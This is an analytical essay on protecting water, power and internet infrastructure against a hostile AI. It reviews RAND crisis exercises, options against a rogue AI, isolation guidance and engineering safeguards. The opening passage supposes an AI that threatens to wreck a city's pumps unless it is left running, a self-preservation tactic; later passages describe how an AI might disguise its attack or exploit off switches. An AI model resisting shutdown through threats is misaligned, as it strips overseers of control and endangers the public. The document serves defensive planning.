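Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on infrastructure too, because it needs data centres, electricity, cooling water and communications networks. It also needs people to replace broken parts. This dependence gives some AIs a reason to spare the grid, as in Sotala's model. It also gives people leverage over AI, since a power company can disconnect a data centre by opening a few circuit breakers.

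An AI that controlled a city's pumps might threaten to wreck them unless people left it running. Carrying out the threat could hurt the AI too, but officials might believe it if the AI expected to be shut down anyway and had little left to lose. Officials who threatened to cut off a data centre would face a similar problem, because hospitals and banks that use it would be cut off too. The AI would have one large advantage in a long stand-off, because people die within days without water, while a copy of an AI can sit on an unpowered disk for years. However, the copy can do nothing in that time and needs somebody to start it again.

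A more careful AI could cut off homes and keep its data centres supplied. Grid companies already choose between customers when they ration power, and a blackout in a city would leave more electricity for everything else. But the AI could easily misjudge which facilities depend on each other, as Texas power companies did in 2021 when they cut off gas facilities that power plants relied on. If it blacked out a suburb, it might also cut power to a pumping station that its cooling system needed, or to the technicians who kept its servers working.

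Backup supplies would keep an AI running for a while in a blackout. Large data centres have diesel generators and often about two days of fuel. A 100 MW data centre running on diesel burns roughly 25,000 litres an hour, or 1.2 million litres in two days, so it would then need 40 large tanker lorries of fuel every two days. People have to refine the diesel and drive the lorries. Some new data centres have their own gas-fired power stations, which can run for as long as the pipeline supplies gas. An AI with these supplies would still depend on people, but it would need to keep running for only a few days longer than a city whose residents keep two days of water at home.

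Mutual dependence would not restrain an AI indifferent to its own survival, such as the "cyber dead hand" that Dubber and Lazar describe. Such an AI might stop running when the power failed, but the damage to pipes and generators would remain.

People would lose most of their leverage over an AI that runs infrastructure if robots could do the repairs. As of 2026, no AI is close to operating without human workers, because just making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers.

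### A crisis exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which officials face an AI that already controls infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of them. In each, a different group of 11 to 14 people, including current and former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers for two hours.

The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

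All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. It didn't know which machines were at risk or where they were, and private companies owned most of them. The players asked instead for ways to shut down particular systems, and for backups that would keep services running in the meantime. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an AI that had taken over a machine's software could block a command to stop.

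The players also wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure before the AI reached it. They had no good list of what to unplug, and disconnecting a water system to save it can leave people without water, as an attack would. Some suggested asking the public to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country needed to recover, and the groups that discussed the idea didn't agree.

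The best response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, the players favoured military moves to deter further aggression, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would be very hard, so a hostile AI could gain time by making its attack look like a foreign government's.

The exercises are most useful as evidence about preparation. People with long experience of government found that they had no plan, no list of machines and no reliable way to talk to one another if the AI had compromised the phone networks. The exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is or whether the players' ideas would work, because Smith and colleagues wrote the AI's success into the scenario.

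### What a global shutdown would cost

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI programs that would fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to use each quickly and without help.

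The nuclear explosions would be meant to disable the AI's computers with electromagnetic pulses. The strongest part of each pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and many data centres are similar to this. Long power lines pick up much more of the pulse than short wires do. The society that used this weapon might therefore leave many of the AI's computers intact while wrecking its own grid, which could cause the kind of long national blackout that William Graham described to Congress. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

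Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it has no single off switch, and its designers built it to route around damage. Most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States, and there are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some. Officials could also try to disable DNS, the internet's address system, by taking over the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day. People would struggle to reach websites without DNS, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses it needed.

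A shutdown would do enormous harm even if it only partly worked. The Rogers outage cut off more than 12 million customers for about 26 hours, or about 13 million customer-days of lost service. About 6 billion people use the internet, so each day of a worldwide shutdown would cause more than 400 times that loss. Rogers' staff could borrow SIM cards from a competitor, but after a worldwide shutdown no competitor would be working. Payments, emergency services and many industrial control systems would fail or fall back on manual work.

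Shutting down the internet would also only contain the AI, because each copy would keep running on its own computer. People would have to find and remove every copy without using the internet. An AI already operating a waterworks could continue to do so, while engineers who might have stopped it remotely would lose their connection.

Vermeer considers AI tools somewhat more promising, though still speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto every computer it could reach and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. Hospitals and power companies would also lose processing power if it reached their computers. Another kind would find and delete the hostile AI. It could use whole data centres, while the hostile AI relied on stolen computers. But it would need almost as much skill and freedom as the hostile AI, and people might lose control of it too. A built-in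 off switch would reduce that danger, but the hostile AI might find and use it.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres or separating one network from another, but thinks they are probably essential to any response. They would do far less harm than the global options, because most of society would keep its electricity and communications. They work only if people know where the AI is running and act before it has spread. Governments could act much sooner if they had agreed beforehand who would disconnect what.

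## Which measures limit the damage?

Disconnecting a network in a crisis does little good if nobody can run the plant afterwards. Utilities can prepare years in advance, and most of the preparations would also help after a storm or a software fault. These measures can keep attackers away from the controls, stop the controls from causing damage, keep a failure from spreading, or shorten the outage. The evidence that they work is patchy, and few are compulsory.

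### Running a plant without its outside connections

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, encourages operators to prepare to keep services running for three months with their vital control systems cut off from every other network. An American version, CI Fortify, began in May 2026 with a target of "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. CI Fortify advises operators to assume that in a conflict their phone and internet links will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network.

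In a July guide written with American and other partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains how to isolate a control network. The control network must not share equipment with the office network or depend on it for services such as checking passwords or setting clocks. In the guide's example, a fictional electricity company disconnects in stages. Remote workers lose access first, followed by office staff on site. The company then cuts all links to the office network, then the less important links to other control networks, and finally all remaining links. The guide recommends testing all vital systems together, since a pumping station tested on its own might pass only because the control room was still connected and kept its clock right.

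In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. The pipeline still worked, but its operators shut down 5,500 miles of it for four days, partly because, by PCAST's account, they did not understand how the whole system fitted together. If the company had practised isolating its controls, it might have kept pumping and billed customers later.

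According to the Australian guide, physical isolation is the most effective protection, but some operators with scattered sites can't achieve it. They have to encrypt what they send over other companies' networks, and some of the cryptography they rely on now has known weaknesses. Isolation also wouldn't protect a utility from an AI it had installed inside the isolated network.

Isolated systems also miss security fixes, and outside specialists can't monitor them. Staff have to carry data in on portable drives, which may be infected, and the machines that check those drives may be out of date. After three months, the company would reconnect with three months of known flaws unless it installed the fixes first. But it would also have missed any faulty updates, such as the one that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024.

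Labour may be the largest cost of manual operation. Keeping one person at a post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. A utility that needed someone at each of six pumping stations for three months would therefore need about 25 people. Braham, the Minnesota city whose pump stopped in July 2026, had two public works employees. Far fewer people are needed if the local controllers still work and staff trust them.

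### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora generator test, has developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) that assumes the attacker will get in. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) assumes the attacker has every password, physical access to the site, expert knowledge of the equipment and all the necessary tools.

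Engineers and managers begin by listing physical outcomes that would stop the organisation from doing its job. They drop any that nobody could cause through a computer and score the rest at 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several scales, including the area affected, the length of the outage, the number of devices involved, the danger to people, the cost, and whether staff could trust the system again afterwards. The scores leave out how likely an attack is. This makes them suitable for planning against a hostile AI, since nobody has a good estimate of that likelihood, but it also means that a company can't use them to decide whether the money would be better spent on flood walls.

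Suppose the worst outcome at one plant is a chemical tank overflowing into a river. The team maps everything the tank's pump depends on, including the PLC that controls it, the level sensor, the laptop engineers use to reprogram the PLC, and the supplier that sends updates. It looks for places where the plant trusts something without checking it. Then it works out what an attacker would have to know and get access to in order to make the tank overflow.

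The last step is to make it impossible to cause the damage through computers alone. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a float switch inside the tank that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high. The PLC can still signal the pump to run, but the pump has no electricity. They call this a "protection" because an attacker can't cause the overflow through computers alone. Alarms and recovery plans are only "mitigations", which make an attack harder or shorten its effects, but they can still be worth having. Months before the 2015 blackout, one Ukrainian power company found an intruder in its office network. Its response didn't remove the intruder, but Freeman and colleagues think it may have caused the intruder enough trouble to spare the company from the attack.

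A float switch that stops the pump when the tank is full prevents only overflow. It won't stop an attacker from draining the tank, and an attacker could still use it to interrupt the process by stopping the pump. A similar safeguard is of little use for a missile interceptor, because the obvious way to make an interceptor safe is to switch it off, which is what an attacker wants.

*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) gives the laboratory's own account of the results. The project began in 2016 with $300,000 and has received more than $40 million in federal money since 2018. Its first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, changed how the company ran its digital systems. At a large gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, the team narrowed down what needed better protection to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. The account gives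 no figures for attacks prevented or damage avoided, so the case for the method rests mostly on engineering arguments. These are fairly strong evidence for a safeguard such as a float switch, but weaker evidence that teams choose the right outcomes to prevent. The laboratory has carried out just over 35 training and security projects with large utilities and military sites, a small number given that the United States has about 450 large water systems alone.

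### The attempt to bring back analogue controls

After crews in Ukraine restored power by hand following a 2015 attack, several American senators wanted to know whether older technology could protect their own grid. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on their bill, states that the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did. The bill proposed that national laboratories test "retro" equipment such as analogue and nondigital controls, according to Electrical Contractor. Security Today (2019) reported that some security experts welcomed the idea, while others thought a return to manual operation would be costly and inefficient.

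Congress passed the Act in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. It set up a voluntary two-year pilot programme for companies and gave the government no new power to regulate them. The committee's version authorised $11.5 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists the task force's results: a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards, a model design for power companies' control networks, 20 categories of weakness in control systems, and a national engineering strategy, which the Department of Energy released in June 2022. Standards organisations have since taken up parts of this work. The list includes no separate study of analogue or manual backups, although some results may still be in draft. The senators originally asked how much protection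 such backups give and at what price, and that question seems to remain largely unanswered. Dubber and Lazar were still calling for government funding for analogue backups in 2025.

The strategy did keep part of the original idea: it encourages engineers to limit the possible damage when they design a system, instead of adding security software later. The Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) described this practice as "beginning to change" how engineers design energy infrastructure. New designs will still take decades to replace equipment already in service.

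### Keeping a failure small

In 2024, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed that each industry set a minimum level of service to maintain even during an attack, including limits on how many people may lack the service and for how long. A related target, "bounded failure", would limit the damage that any single failure could do as it spread. PCAST left each industry to set the numbers.

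Suppose the target for water is that no more than 10,000 people may go without it for more than two days. The hypothetical town of 50,000 would miss this target because it stores one day's water, has no crews to run the system by hand and needs five days for repairs, which would leave everyone without water for four days. It could meet the target by training crews or by storing three days' water. It could also divide its network into five zones of 10,000 people, each with its own pumps and controls, but one flaw could still stop all five if they used the same controllers.

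Supplier variety reduces that risk, and PCAST recommends considering it, but it costs money every year. Freeman and colleagues note that a utility may settle on one make of device so that field staff have less to learn. A company with 100 identical controllers might keep ten spares that fit anywhere. With four makes of 25 each, it would need 40 spares to have ten for whichever make failed, as well as four sets of training and updates. But a flaw in one make would disable 25 controllers instead of all 100. Neighbouring utilities could get some of the same benefit more cheaply if each chose a different make, though the crews they lent one another would be less familiar with the equipment.

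Dividing an electricity grid is harder, because each part must generate about as much power as it uses. Areas that did so kept their power in the 2003 blackout. But a separate grid can import little power when it runs short, as happened in Texas in 2021. Direct-current links like Québec's let separate grids exchange some power, but they need expensive converter stations.

PCAST also warns that the usual response to a failure, strengthening the part that failed, leads people to trust that part more and build more services on it. It would instead have companies undergo stress tests to find out how much they could lose and still deliver a minimum level of service. It also wants a classified national map of shared suppliers and single points of failure, because it believes adversaries understand American infrastructure better than Americans do. Such a map would be extremely valuable to a hostile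 AI, so the map's owners would have to protect it better than most of the systems it shows.

### Spare parts and spare people

In *Automation, Autonomy & Megacities 2025*, Bochman and Assante (2017) imagine an attack that permanently disables pumps, controllers and communications equipment across Bangkok's water system. The manufacturers soon run out of replacements, and the city has too few staff to visit every broken device. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such an attack would work, but the shortage is realistic. A utility that normally replaces five controllers a year might think ten spares generous. If an attack destroyed 100, five crews each fitting four a day could replace them all in five days if they had the parts, but the ten spares would run out on the first day. According to the Australian guide, operators are also likely to compete for fuel, chemicals and repair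 specialists in a crisis.

Spare workers are expensive too. Suppose the invented town spends $400,000 a year, or $8 per resident, on four extra workers so that it can run its pumps by hand. In a five-day attack, they would prevent the loss of 200,000 person-days of water. The town would pay $100 for each person-day saved if such an attack came once every 50 years, and $1,000 if it came once every 500 years. The real cost is probably lower, because the workers can do maintenance between attacks and would be just as useful after a storm.

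A town council might well pay $8 a person for that. A private water company has less reason to, since its customers bear most of the harm when the supply fails. PCAST expects its proposals to cost the government little and companies more, and thinks many companies will pay because reliability is good for business. This seems optimistic for small utilities with no competitors. PCAST says laws may be necessary where companies put the short term first, and notes that the better-defended industries are arguably the regulated ones.

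### What is compulsory, what has money and what is only proposed

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| US grid reliability and security standards | Law, with fines | No clean comparison with an unregulated grid |
| Securing Energy Infrastructure Act | Law, but taking part was voluntary | Standards and a strategy, no listed study of analogue backups |
| Consequence-driven engineering | Federal money, voluntary | Case studies by the laboratory that developed it |
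| CI Fortify | Voluntary guidance, with trial assessments | No published results |
| PCAST's minimum service levels | Proposal | None |
| CSIS's plan for a large AI attack | Proposal | None |
| Fragile Foundations Sprint | Volunteers and donations | Findings not yet published |

The grid standards go back to a 2005 law, which was a response to both physical and computer threats, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. They cover restart plans as well as security, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. American water systems face lighter requirements. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write an emergency plan, but it doesn't specify how long they must be able to run without computers. Smaller systems, which are the great majority, are exempt.

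Although CI Fortify is advice, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to come up in lawsuits, insurance disputes and regulators' examinations after an attack (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). CISA, the agency that runs the initiative, has lost many of the regional staff who would carry out the assessments, though it has approval to hire 329 people.

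CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber, is mostly about coordination. CISA is supposed to lead the civilian response to a national cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other agencies. Faulhaber would give it more authority and create a physical operations centre where officials could work together if digital communications failed. He also proposes sharing threat information faster, developing AI for defence and getting more companies into exercises such as CISA's biennial Cyber Storm. The plan addresses a real weakness, since officials in RAND's exercises worried about how they would talk to one another, but it would do little to help a water operator whose pump has stopped.

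The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) is a 100-day project, running from 3 September to 10 December, in which volunteers look for ways to help small and rural utilities that can't afford much security. The organisers don't expect these utilities to use AI defences, and suggest adding engineering or removing connections instead. Their advice includes "if you can't protect it, disconnect it" and a "Day Without Internet" drill in which staff work manually. Such a drill costs little and would quickly show whether staff still know how to start the pumps by hand.

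One of the project's five working groups is examining more unusual ideas, including some that could do harm. The organisers mention BrickerBot, a program that disabled poorly protected devices on the internet. Its design did not account for the many medical devices that ran the same software.

### An attacker who comes back

Unlike a storm, an attacker may strike again because the first attempt failed. This matters most for measures that get used up, such as stored water. Suppose the invented town's pumps can deliver 25% more water than it uses, so that refilling its one-day tower takes four days. A one-day outage empties the tower, but nobody goes without water. If another one-day outage starts three days after the first ends, the tower holds only three-quarters of a day's supply, and the town has no water for six hours. The same happens with every later attack at that interval.

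Spare controllers may last only until the next attack if they contain the flaw that let the attacker disable the first set. Freeman and colleagues point out that an organisation may be unable to use a restored system because the risk of a follow-on attack is too high. Restoration times estimated for a single failure will then be far too short.

A grid is especially vulnerable during a restart because the early steps are delicate. In November 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had power company crews restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of mock attackers interfered. The attackers undid some of the crews' work, so the crews had to restore parts of the grid more than once. Ordinary restart drills, without attackers, are still useful for finding broken equipment but are much less useful for estimating how long a restart would take during an attack.

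An attacker could also exploit the defences. If a utility disconnects its controls at every serious alarm, a series of false alarms could exhaust the staff who have to run the plant by hand, or lead managers to ignore the next one. The Australian guide's staged plan reduces this risk, because a doubtful alarm only has to trigger the less disruptive early steps.

Sharing information works well against an attacker who moves from one target to the next, since the next one can close the route used against the last. It would help much less if hundreds of copies of an AI attacked hundreds of utilities on the same night.

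Physical limits hold up best against repeated attacks. A float switch works as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first, provided that somebody maintains it and the attacker has nobody on site to tamper with it. A capable attacker would look for an outcome that the engineers had not prevented, so they would have to check for such gaps again as the plant changed. Manual operation is also hard to defeat remotely, but it depends on people, who need sleep and whom Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace gradually. A crew that can run the pumps for five days may not manage three months, so a utility that plans for repeated attacks needs a second crew as well as a second set of parts.
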